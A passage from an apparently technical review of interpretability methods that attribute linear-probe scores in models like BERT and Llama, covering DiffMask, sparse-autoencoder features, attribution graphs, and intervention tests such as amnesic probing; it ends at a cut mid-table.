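where $k_i$ is 1 for a vector it keeps and 0 for one it replaces. The model then computes the remaining layers from the altered vectors. Training pushes the classifier to keep as few vectors as possible while the output stays within a fixed distance of the original. Because a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, the classifier makes random choices during training, drawn from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and still allows gradients.

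This design avoids several of the problems because the scores at every layer explain the same output and lie between 0 and 1, and the learned replacement can adapt to the layer's offset. De Cao and colleagues reject replacing vectors with zeros because doing so assumes that a zero vector carries no information.

One test of the method uses a task where the correct attribution to hidden states is known. A small network receives a series of digits and a query such as "8 and 1", and must decide whether there are more 8s than 1s. It first processes each digit together with the query, then reads the resulting vectors in order with a recurrent layer, and is right more than 99% of the time. The vectors of digits in the query cluster clearly apart from those of other digits, so the first layer must filter out the other digits and the recurrent layer must count the rest. The correct attribution therefore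 gives equal credit to every 8 and every 1, and none to other digits.

De Cao and colleagues measured how far each method was from this answer, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. DiffMask scored 0.00. Integrated gradients scored 0.27, as did an exact search for the smallest set of vectors that preserves the answer. Two methods that add noise to the vectors scored 0.18 and 0.24. The exact search failed because it kept only one 8, which is enough for the answer "more 8s", and discarded all the other digits the network had counted. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The network may have used a vector even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

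The comparison left out gradient-times-activation scores and used a network with two-dimensional hidden states, which is far simpler than BERT. BERT allows a similar check when it classifies the sentiment of a sentence. The final classifier reads only the opening token's vector from the last layer, so no other vector in that layer can affect the prediction. DiffMask gave that vector the highest score in 99% of cases, compared with 71% for one of the noise methods.

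In the same sentiment model, DiffMask could remove the opening token and the separator from the input without changing the output, but it usually kept their hidden states in later layers. A position can therefore gain importance with depth even when its input token has none. In a 24-layer BERT that answers questions, more than half of the hidden states were not needed after layer 9. This share can be compared between layers because the criterion and the output are the same at every layer.

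Nobody seems to have applied DiffMask to a probe, but for a linear probe on averaged vectors it would amount to something familiar. Replacing the tokens in a set $M$ lowers the logit by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} w \cdot (h_i - r_\ell)$$

If $r_\ell$ is the layer's average vector, each term is the centred score divided by $n$. A linear probe therefore doesn't need a trained masking classifier. Masking would be more useful for a probe with a hidden layer, or for tracing a token vector's effect through the rest of the model.

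*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares learned masks with gradients for ranking a language model's attention heads and feed-forward networks, which requires scores that are comparable across layers. Its measure is higher when the top-ranked components preserve more of the model's performance. On four tasks about subject-verb agreement, gradient times input scored between 1.10 and 1.26, almost the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. The paper's own method, which learns masks, did better than both on all eight tasks.

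*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a different common unit, an estimate of how much information about each input word every layer retains. In theory, this quantity doesn't depend on scale or offset, because changing either one destroys no information. But a probe may not use all the information that a layer retains.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

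The choice of layer also affects comparisons between attribution methods. In image recognition, researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that this gives Grad-CAM a much easier task, because it has to explain only the end of the network. They treated the first part of the network as preprocessing, explained only the second part, and tested every method at the same three depths.

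One test arranged four images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the correct image. An even spread would put 25% there. At the pixels, gradient methods produced noisy maps that hardly reflected the grid. At the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's apparent advantage had come largely from the layer it uses.

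The scores explain only the probe, which is equally shallow at every layer, while the preprocessing before it grows from one BERT layer to twelve. Scores at layer 12 therefore explain their probes no less exactly than scores at layer 1 do, but more processing separates them from the words.

Rao and colleagues also found that smoothing the maps of gradient times input improved them greatly in a network without batch normalisation, a step that centres a layer's inputs around zero. Smoothing brought no consistent improvement in networks with this step. They suggest that centring makes the sign of each contribution nearly random and moves the evidence for or against a class into the biases. Centring a probe's scores may likewise move some of the explanation into the constant term.

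No layer is best for attribution in general. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested several methods across the layers of an image network and found that every method's results depended strongly on the layer. Almost every method scored best at layer 14 on one measure of quality, while scores on another measure were higher at later layers.

### Gradient reliability across depth

A recent experiment suggests that gradients can be biased towards early layers. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort a list of numbers. Ye ranked each model's 16 attention heads and four feed-forward networks by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell after ablating each one. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten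 training runs.

For sorting, gradients overrated heads in the second layer and underrated those in the last. Average gradient sizes from the first layer to the last were 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052, so a head's layer affected its rank regardless of its importance.

Part of the disagreement comes from redundancy. Removing one overrated component lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, but removing all of a model's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times more damage than the individual results predict. That overstates the effect, because removing several components should do more damage than removing one even if they work independently. The result is still a reason not to treat single ablations as the truth or blame the gradient for every disagreement.

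These gradients are taken with respect to a model's weights and pass through all the layers above. A probe's gradient stops at the probed layer, so it doesn't tend to shrink or grow with depth in the same way. Ye's results apply more directly to attributions that trace a probe's output back to the input words, and to plain gradients of a model's own output at different layers.

### Comparisons that are safe

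Within one sentence and one layer, the order of a linear probe's signed scores for one class reliably describes the probe, because scale, confidence and offset can't change that order. They don't affect comparisons of a token's rank between two layers either, but a difference in rank may come from the probes or from token mixing. Retraining the probes several times shows how large a difference must be to exceed the variation between training runs.

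Comparing two versions of a sentence with the same number of tokens is safer still. If $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the vectors at position $i$ before and after two words swap places, the difference $w \cdot (h'_i - h_i)$ contains no offset. Dividing it by the total change over all positions also removes the scale. Researchers could then report, for example, that the two swapped positions account for 70% of the change in the logit at layer 3 and 40% at layer 9. These percentages describe positions rather than words, and they are meaningful only where the total change is clearly different from zero.

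For a whole test set, the covariance method from the discussion of suppressors can divide the variance in the probe's output into shares. The contributions need centring first, because otherwise an offset adds to each word's contribution in proportion to how much of the sentence the word makes up. That proportion varies between sentences and may be related to the label. The shares should be reported with the probe's accuracy, because half of a weak signal can be less than a fifth of a strong one.

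Researchers cannot use any of these shares to determine whether the vector at "a" holds more information about the object's number at layer 8 than at layer 2. They can instead train a probe on that vector alone at each layer, as in the test for suppressors, and compare accuracy on the same sentences and labels. Accuracy has the same unit and chance level in every layer, and a shared offset cannot inflate it.

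## Probe scores as attribution targets in large language models

Even if we know that a probe uses the vector at "a", we don't know what in that vector it uses. A token vector in a large language model has thousands of dimensions, and most of its content is unrelated to any one property. Recent studies still explain the score of a probe or similar classifier, but they attribute it to other parts of the network, such as sparse features, attention heads, or paths through the layers.

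### From token vectors to sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each token vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features:

$$h_i = \sum_k f_{ik}\, v_k + r_i$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $f_{ik}$ is its activation at token $i$, which is zero for almost all features. The remainder $r_i$ contains a constant and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Many features activate on something a person can name, such as plural nouns.

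To measure a feature's effect exactly, a researcher changes its activation from $a$ to $a'$ and runs the rest of the network again, once per feature. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all features together. For an output $m$, the estimate is

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The new value $a'$ usually comes from a second, slightly different input. If there is no such input, $a'$ is zero, and the estimate is the gradient-times-activation score with its sign reversed.

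Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied attribution patching to SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They found the estimates accurate except in the earliest layers, where the method understated the true effects, so they used a version based on integrated gradients. In one experiment, they explained the output of a classifier instead of the language model's next word. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses, using training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%.

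The attribution picked out 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. Ablating these 55 raised the match with profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to guessing. Token scores would have been less useful here, because the vector at a single word can contain information about both gender and profession.

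### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used the same approach to test whether a model represents grammatical concepts such as the plural in the same way across languages such as French and Turkish. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, a model trained for 23 languages.

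They took annotated sentences in those 23 languages and summed each sentence's token vectors from layer 16, the middle of the network. For every combination of language and grammatical category, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a logistic regression on these sums. They also trained an SAE for each model on the same layer, using mostly English text. They then estimated each SAE feature's effect on each probe's logit and kept the 32 features with the largest effects.

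The probe and the SAE use the same layer, so nothing nonlinear comes between a feature's activation and the logit. Substituting the SAE's sum into a linear probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gives

$$z = b + \sum_k (w \cdot v_k) \sum_i f_{ik} + \sum_i w \cdot r_i$$

If $w \cdot v_k$ is 0.5 and the feature has activations of 2 and 3 at two tokens, it adds 2.5 to the logit. Setting both activations to zero removes exactly 2.5, so attribution patching is exact in this setting.

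For the same grammatical category, the top features of different languages overlapped by up to 50% (the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list). For two lists of 32, this means about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Features that are active in most sentences could appear in many lists whatever the category, so the overlap between different grammatical values, such as masculine and past tense, is a better baseline than the overlap between random lists. Random lists would share almost nothing because the SAE has about 33,000 features, whereas the overlap between different values averaged 13.9%. It was 40.6% for masculine and singular, which many languages express in the same word ending.

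Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features and remeasured the probes' accuracy. They called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. For Llama 3, ablating all multilingual features lowered the average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64%. They conclude that a small set of highly multilingual features explains most of the probes' behaviour.

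However, they chose this quarter by the strength of each feature's effect as well as the number of languages that share it. The drop to 64% could therefore come from the features' strength alone. Removing the largest terms from a sum is also bound to change the result. The ablation shows that the probes depend on relatively few features, but a probe retrained on the remaining ones might still recover the grammatical category.

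Summing token vectors also makes sentence length easy for a probe to detect, because any component that all the vectors share grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues describe their probes as predicting the presence of a grammatical feature, and a long sentence is more likely to contain a plural noun or a past-tense verb. A feature that is active at nearly every token could therefore help the probes in every language without representing any grammar. Testing the probes on sentences of equal length would show how much this matters.

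Length can't explain everything, because many of the top features had recognisable grammatical meanings. Brinkmann and colleagues also set single features to a multiple of their highest normal activation while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other grammatical categories, though for some categories changing one feature was not enough. Some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on the model's output.

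### Attention heads and source tokens

Popovič and Färber attributed a probe's decision to attention heads, then to the tokens those heads read from. Their probes identify the relation, such as "child" or "crosses", between two entities in a sentence. The model receives the sentence with the entities blanked out and has to fill them in. The probe takes as input what each head adds to the residual stream at the position just before the model writes the second entity.

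The probes chose among five relations, with five training examples of each, and reached about 90 to 91% accuracy on four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on the combined attention state, not separated by head, reached 75 to 87%. When the researchers kept only what each head took from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65%, so the other tokens supplied much of the useful information.

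To explain a prediction, Popovič and Färber compare the weights of the predicted relation $\hat{c}$ with an average of the other relations' weights:

$$\Delta w = w_{\hat{c}} - \sum_{c \neq \hat{c}} \pi_c\, w_c$$

The factors $\pi_c$ are the probe's probabilities for the other relations, rescaled to sum to one. Multiplying each input by its entry in $\Delta w$ and summing the products for one head gives the HeadScore. Each head's contribution is a sum with one term per source token, so the same calculation on each term gives a TokenScore.

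These are gradient-times-activation scores for the predicted relation's log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the relation's probability. The gradient of the log-odds is exactly $\Delta w$, so these scores don't include the slope $p(1-p)$, unlike scores based on $p$ itself.

Popovič and Färber warn that the scores explain the probe's decision, not the language model's internal computation. Because of token mixing, a high TokenScore at "bridge" also does not necessarily mean that the information came from that word.

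The researchers used TokenScores to check whether the probes merely recognise typical words. They made the task harder by having the probes choose among 16 relations, which lowered the average F1 score to between 67 and 72%. For each relation, they calculated how characteristic each word was of the training examples. These values had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the TokenScores. In 5 to 8% of the errors, the TokenScores followed the characteristic words closely enough to suggest that these words had misled the probe.

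Popovič and Färber conclude that typical words do not drive most decisions. But about half of the positive TokenScore fell on words characteristic of the predicted relation. A comparison with randomly distributed scores would show whether this is a lot, since that depends on how many of the words in a sentence are characteristic. The 5 to 8% figure covers only errors, but a probe can also reach the right answer by recognising a typical word.

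The probes did best on relations where a few heads accounted for nearly all of the HeadScore. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". Popovič and Färber suggest that the concentration of HeadScores could indicate a probe's quality when labelled test data are scarce. However, they selected up to 3,000 input numbers per relation and trained on only five examples of each relation. Many different sets of weights can fit so few examples, so it would be useful to check the HeadScores by retraining on other examples.

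### Tracing a graph from a probe

An attribution graph is meant to show the chain of computation that features, heads and tokens are part of, usually for the model's next word. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trace the graph from a probe's score, a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. They give the example of a report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue the report with a harmless word, "removed", and a graph for that word may not show how the model detected that the message was toxic.

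Palit and colleagues start with two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. At each layer, they average the last token's vectors for each set, subtract one average from the other, and rescale the difference to length one. The probe's score for a new prompt is the dot product of this direction with the prompt's last-token vector at that layer.

They then replace the model's feed-forward networks with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates those networks using sparse features that can each contribute to several later layers. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights, rescaling factors and nonlinear functions fixed. This makes the rest of the network linear, so they can calculate how much each feature adds to later features and to the probe's score. They keep the features that together explain 80% of the effect on the target, and the connections that explain 95% of what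 remains.

To test the graphs, they built a second graph for each prompt's predicted next token. They then ablated the features that appear only in the probe's graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. Each cell shows the change in the probe's score, followed by the share of prompts for which the model's top next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe graph only | Next-token graph only | Both graphs |
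|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2 (0%) | −0.7 (100%) | −66.0 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4 (0%) | +0.4 (100%) | −27.7 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1 (0%) | +0.5 (92%) | +10.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0 (25%) | 0.0 (100%) | −38.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents a concept and chooses its next word by separate mechanisms. Part of this separation follows from the design, because the features that appear only in the next-token graph had already scored as unimportant to the probe in the attribution. The next-token graph can also include features from layers after the one the probe reads, and removing these cannot change the probe's score. The next-token group was also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe group. Ablating the same number of random features would show how many of the changed tokens are due to the number of features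 removed.

The last column is evidence against a clean separation. For toxicity, the shared features affected the probe's score more than the features unique to the probe's graph did. For truthfulness, removing the shared features eliminated 93% of the score and changed two thirds of the next tokens. Even removing the features unique to the probe's graph changed the next token for a quarter of the prompts.

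The results on Llama-3.2-1B are weaker. The truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time, its graph had about 11 features of its own, and removing them had almost no effect. For sentiment, removing the probe's own features moved the score from −0.47 to +2.40. That is about five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude.

The graphs are more convincing as evidence of what a probe responds to. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences on the same topic, so that it would detect harmful intent rather than keywords. But two features in the first layer, which respond to slurs and expletives, largely explained how confident the probe was. The main sentiment feature was about equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it indicated the type of text rather than the opinion.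 One of the most informative truthfulness features responds to place names, which occur in both the true sentence "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" and the false one "The capital of Japan is Osaka".

### Predicting probe accuracy from the graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They built graphs for 100 prompts at every layer for each of the four concepts and described each graph with 35 numbers, such as the density of its connections. They averaged these numbers over the prompts and trained a regression to predict the probe's accuracy at that layer from the averages. For Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91 on combinations of concept and layer left out of training, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer.

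That baseline is low largely because the four concepts differ in average accuracy. After subtracting each concept's average, the layer alone gives a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.93 for the graphs. Neighbouring layers also make the prediction easier. When the regression predicts the accuracy at layer 14, its training data may include layers 13 and 15 for the same concept, and from the middle of the network onwards, the graphs of neighbouring layers share about 90% of their features.

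Leaving out a whole concept is a harder test. On Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. On Llama-3.2-1B, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 depending on the concept. Llama's correlation within concepts was also only 0.34, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so the 0.91 figure may not hold for other models.

The probe in the graph also differs from the probe whose accuracy the regression predicts. The graph starts from the difference between the class averages, but Palit and colleagues adjust this direction for correlations between dimensions before measuring accuracy. The adjusted direction can give weight to a pure suppressor, whose average is the same in both classes, while the unadjusted difference gives it none. The graph may therefore omit features on which the measured accuracy depends. Palit and colleagues suggest using graph structure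 as a probe-free sign of how well a model has learned a concept, but they need labelled examples to find the direction from which each graph starts.

### The belief point

Palit and colleagues traced the graphs for their ablations from a layer they call the belief point, where the average score of the positive class rises most steeply from one layer to the next. They chose this layer over the one with the highest accuracy because a layer can pass on information that an earlier one produced. This concern is reasonable, but finding the belief point means comparing scores from different probes, which has all the problems of comparing layers.

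In this case, we can work out what the comparison measures. Let $\mu^+_\ell$ and $\mu^-_\ell$ be the class averages at layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ the point halfway between them, and $\hat\theta_\ell$ the probe's direction. The average score of the positive class is

$$\hat\theta_\ell \cdot \mu^+_\ell = \hat\theta_\ell \cdot m_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu^+_\ell - \mu^-_\ell \rVert$$

Only the second term depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose this distance is 20 at two neighbouring layers, but the projection of the midpoint rises from 10 to 40. The average score then rises from 20 to 50 for the positive class and from 0 to 30 for the negative class, although the classes are no further apart. The distance itself can also grow just because all the vectors get longer, as they do in many language models.

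The same offset may explain the odd results for reasoning. The scores of reasoning prompts fall below zero between layers 6 and 14, which Palit and colleagues interpret as temporary suppression of the concept. But the boundary between the classes is at $\hat\theta_\ell \cdot m_\ell$, not at zero, so a negative score does not mean that the prompt belongs to the other class. They subtract the layer-0 score in their plot, but this does not remove an offset that changes from layer to layer.

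In practice, the belief point also had to be in a range of layers with nearly the best accuracy. Layer 1 was still chosen for truthfulness in Llama, although the probe barely beats guessing there. A better way to measure what a layer contributes would be to project the vectors before and after it onto the same direction and see how much the gap between the two classes grows.

### How reliable feature attributions are

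The gradient estimate for a linear probe is exact if the features come from the probed layer, but only approximate if they come from earlier layers or if the target is the model's own output. Several studies from 2026 have tested such approximations by changing features and measuring the effect.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input, and the probe's weights as ways to attribute the scores of linear and nonlinear probes to SAE features. The attributions predicted the effects of inserting features better than chance, but not the effects of removing them. For a linear probe's own logit, gradient times input gives the exact effect of removing a feature, so the failure on removal presumably comes from nonlinear probes or from effects on something other than the logit.

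Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared how well gradients and probe coefficients predict a feature's effect on the model's answer. Their probe regresses the answer's log-probability on how strongly the last token's vector points along the feature's direction. Across four combinations of a language model and a sparse autoencoder, when ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in only 17 to 35%. The probe does worse than chance partly because it uses only the last token. It predicts no change for a feature that is active only at other tokens, and Guo and colleagues count this as wrong.

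Probes also overestimated the effects. For a typical feature, the effect estimated from the gradient was 3 to 5% of the probe's coefficient. Guo and colleagues illustrate one reason with two quantities that are always equal. If the model uses only the second, a probe on the first finds a perfect relationship, but changing the first has no effect.

Gradient estimates also become less accurate for large shifts. When the researchers shifted the vectors by as much as a feature's highest normal activation, gradients still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that amount, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most features. Steering experiments such as those of Brinkmann and colleagues often need activations above the normal range, where a feature's gradient score may be a poor guide to its effect.

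Attribution graphs can also miss features that become active only after an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero. In 74 to 89% of cases, ablating one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept. A standard graph does not account for these changes. On one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, its median error in predicting the next layer's activations was 0.74, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Selecting the features again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.12.

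The problem was much smaller for SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, where the standard graph had an error of 0.08. Palit and colleagues say their transcoders use this rule, so their graphs may be less affected. But in most of their tests they ablated over a hundred features together, and Li's improved predictions became less accurate as more features were ablated.

Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The standard graph's average error was 0.146, while the improved graph's was 0.285, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. The features that switch on or off produce a larger change than actually occurs in the model. The SAE's reconstruction error normally cancels the excess, but Li's test left this error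 at its old value.

An SAE's features depend on its training run. Li trained SAEs on the same layers from different random starting points and tried to express each feature of one as a combination of features of another. Only 20% of the features had a good match with a single feature in the other SAE. Brinkmann and colleagues compared languages within one SAE per model, so they did not need to match features between SAEs, but the overlap of up to 50% might differ in another training run.

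## Intervention tests of whether the model uses what a probe finds

Gradient scores can't show that the model uses the information a probe finds, however precisely they trace the probe's answer. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on layer 8 of BERT and then replaces the weights in layers 9 to 12 with random values. BERT's predictions become useless, but the probe's accuracy and every token's score stay the same, because neither depends on anything above layer 8. This is true even if the gradient is traced back to the input words, since that path runs only through the layers below. An intervention test includes the later layers, because the researcher changes a vector partway through the computation, lets the model finish, and observes what happens to its output.

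### Information that a model doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on a task that could not require the properties they later probed for. The encoders had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For tense, the researchers kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They did the same for subject number and object number, keeping only singulars. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs.

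The table shows how accurately probes then recovered each property from a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with one value only | Ordinary pairs, random starting word vectors | One value only, random starting word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
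| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes did about equally well whether or not the encoder's training data allowed it to use the property. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with, but the two kinds of training data gave similar results even when the starting vectors were random.

The automatic labels used to sort the sentences matched the benchmark's in only 88 to 89% of cases, so some present-tense verbs probably remained in the past-tense data. The results also show only that an encoder trained on ordinary pairs would have much the same probe accuracy if it ignored tense, not that it does ignore tense.

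In an artificial version of the task, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller hidden states. Networks with spare capacity may keep information they don't use.

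### Moving a hidden state along the probe's gradient

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used a probe's gradient to change a model's internal state rather than to score its inputs. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and updates its state at each step. They trained probes to predict from this state whether the verb would be singular or plural. The probes were already less accurate at the subject in sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb form.

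They therefore paused the model after the subject, computed the probe's error $E$ against the correct label, and moved the state a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$h' = h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

For a linear probe with the usual logistic loss, this equals $h + 0.5\,(y-p)\,w$, where $y$ is 1 for "plural" and 0 for "singular", and $p$ is the probe's probability of "plural". The edit therefore moves $h$ along $w$, the same direction used to rank tokens in the gradient score.

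The model then processed the rest of the sentence. On a test of long-distance agreement, the share of sentences where it gave the correct verb the higher probability rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense variants, which replace the original words with random ones of the same grammatical type, the share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The test has only 41 original sentences and nine variants of each, so the model got about three more originals and 18 more variants right. Its predictions for other words hardly changed. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The edit lowered the log-probability of "suggest" by 0.74 and raised that of "suggests" by 0.06.

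The higher accuracy means that the model's later steps respond to the direction the probe found. It doesn't mean that the model has become better at grammar, because the edit uses the correct answer. It also doesn't show that the unedited model relies on this direction, since the edit might work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Testing for reliance requires removing information that the model already has.

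### Erasing a property by projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties from BERT's token vectors and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear probe and removed the component of each vector that the probe reads. For a probe with one weight vector $w$, this step is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

With the weights (2, −1) and the token vector (3, 1), the projection and the squared length of $w$ are both 5. The new vector is (3, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 2), and its projection is 2 − 2 = 0. After every vector is changed this way, the probe gives the same answer for all of them. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers trained a new probe on the changed vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until the best linear probe's accuracy was within one point of that from always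 guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

They applied it to BERT's last layer for six properties. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The input in this experiment had no masked words, so BERT's accuracy started at 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
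|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could predict phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but erasing them did not hurt performance. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with under 5 for random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's output layer uses it. The evidence that the layer uses dependency relations is much weaker, because erasing them lowered performance by 87 points, while removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82.

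Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. With only six properties, however, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase-boundary result is more convincing evidence, but it shows only that BERT's last step doesn't need the information. When the researchers hid the words and erased phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, BERT's predictions got somewhat worse.

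The drop in accuracy also depended on the kind of word. With the word hidden, erasing the coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one example, BERT predicted "a" before the erasure and "final" after it.

Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech earliest in BERT's layers. But when the words were visible, erasing this information did the most damage at layer 11, 41 points more than the random control. A probe could identify parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. The effect may peak late partly because few layers remain to rebuild the missing information. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after an erasure in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 after an erasure higher up.

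### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Erasing a property from every word's vector at once can't show which vectors matter. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied INLP to one position and one layer at a time. They masked the verb in Wikipedia sentences and tested whether BERT still preferred the form that agrees with the subject.

Erasing grammatical number from the subject noun's vector lowered BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the masked verb lowered accuracy only after layer 9. Probes could recover the noun's number almost perfectly in every layer, so the last few layers still encode number at the noun even though BERT no longer needs it there to choose the verb.

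BERT also represents number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verbs' directions from a noun's vector didn't hurt performance, nor did removing the nouns' directions at the hidden verb. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted number for both almost perfectly, but erasing its directions at the hidden verb had little effect. The token scores for object number in BERT come from a linear probe on averaged vectors, which has to use a single direction for nouns, verbs and articles. A token can therefore score high along a direction that BERT doesn't use for that kind of word.

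Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to trace how information about the subject's grammatical number reaches the hidden verb. Preventing the verb from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points, even when they blocked it over many layers. Preventing all tokens from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by up to about 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other tokens.

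An article could be one of these intermediaries, but the experiment didn't test articles separately. A researcher could test them with "The farmers sold the horse that was lame" and "The farmers sold the horses that were lame", hiding the second verb in both. They would copy the vector at the second "the" from one sentence into the other and check whether BERT's preference for "was" or "were" changes. The word "the" is the same in both sentences, so any effect would have to come from contextual information in its vector.

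### Plural features that do and don't affect the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on single SAE features. They used pairs of prompts such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and copied one feature's activation at the subject from one prompt to the other. They then measured how much Pythia-70M preferred singular to plural forms across 367 verbs. If $B_s$ and $B_p$ are the preferences for the two original prompts and $B_{p \to s}$ is the preference after giving the plural prompt the feature's singular value, the strength of the effect is

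$$\frac{B_{p \to s} - B_p}{B_s - B_p}$$

A strength of 1 means that changing this one feature makes the plural prompt behave like the singular one.

In Pythia, some of the features that mark plural nouns do not affect the verb when changed. A probe for number could still read them, so a high attribution score is weak evidence that a feature matters for agreement.

An intervention can also wrongly suggest that the model uses a feature for a task. Raising one feature in the fifth layer pushed the model strongly towards plural verbs. But in prompts such as "The man that the dog sees", the feature's normal activation followed the number of "dog" rather than the subject, "man". The model therefore doesn't use this feature to make the later verb agree with "man", even though raising it changes the verb. For this reason, Solinsky and Pakhomov also required a feature's normal values to differ clearly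 between singular and plural prompts.

The table gives the strongest feature that they found in each model's input embeddings for prompts of this type.

| Model | Plural prompt made singular | Singular prompt made plural |
|---|---|---|
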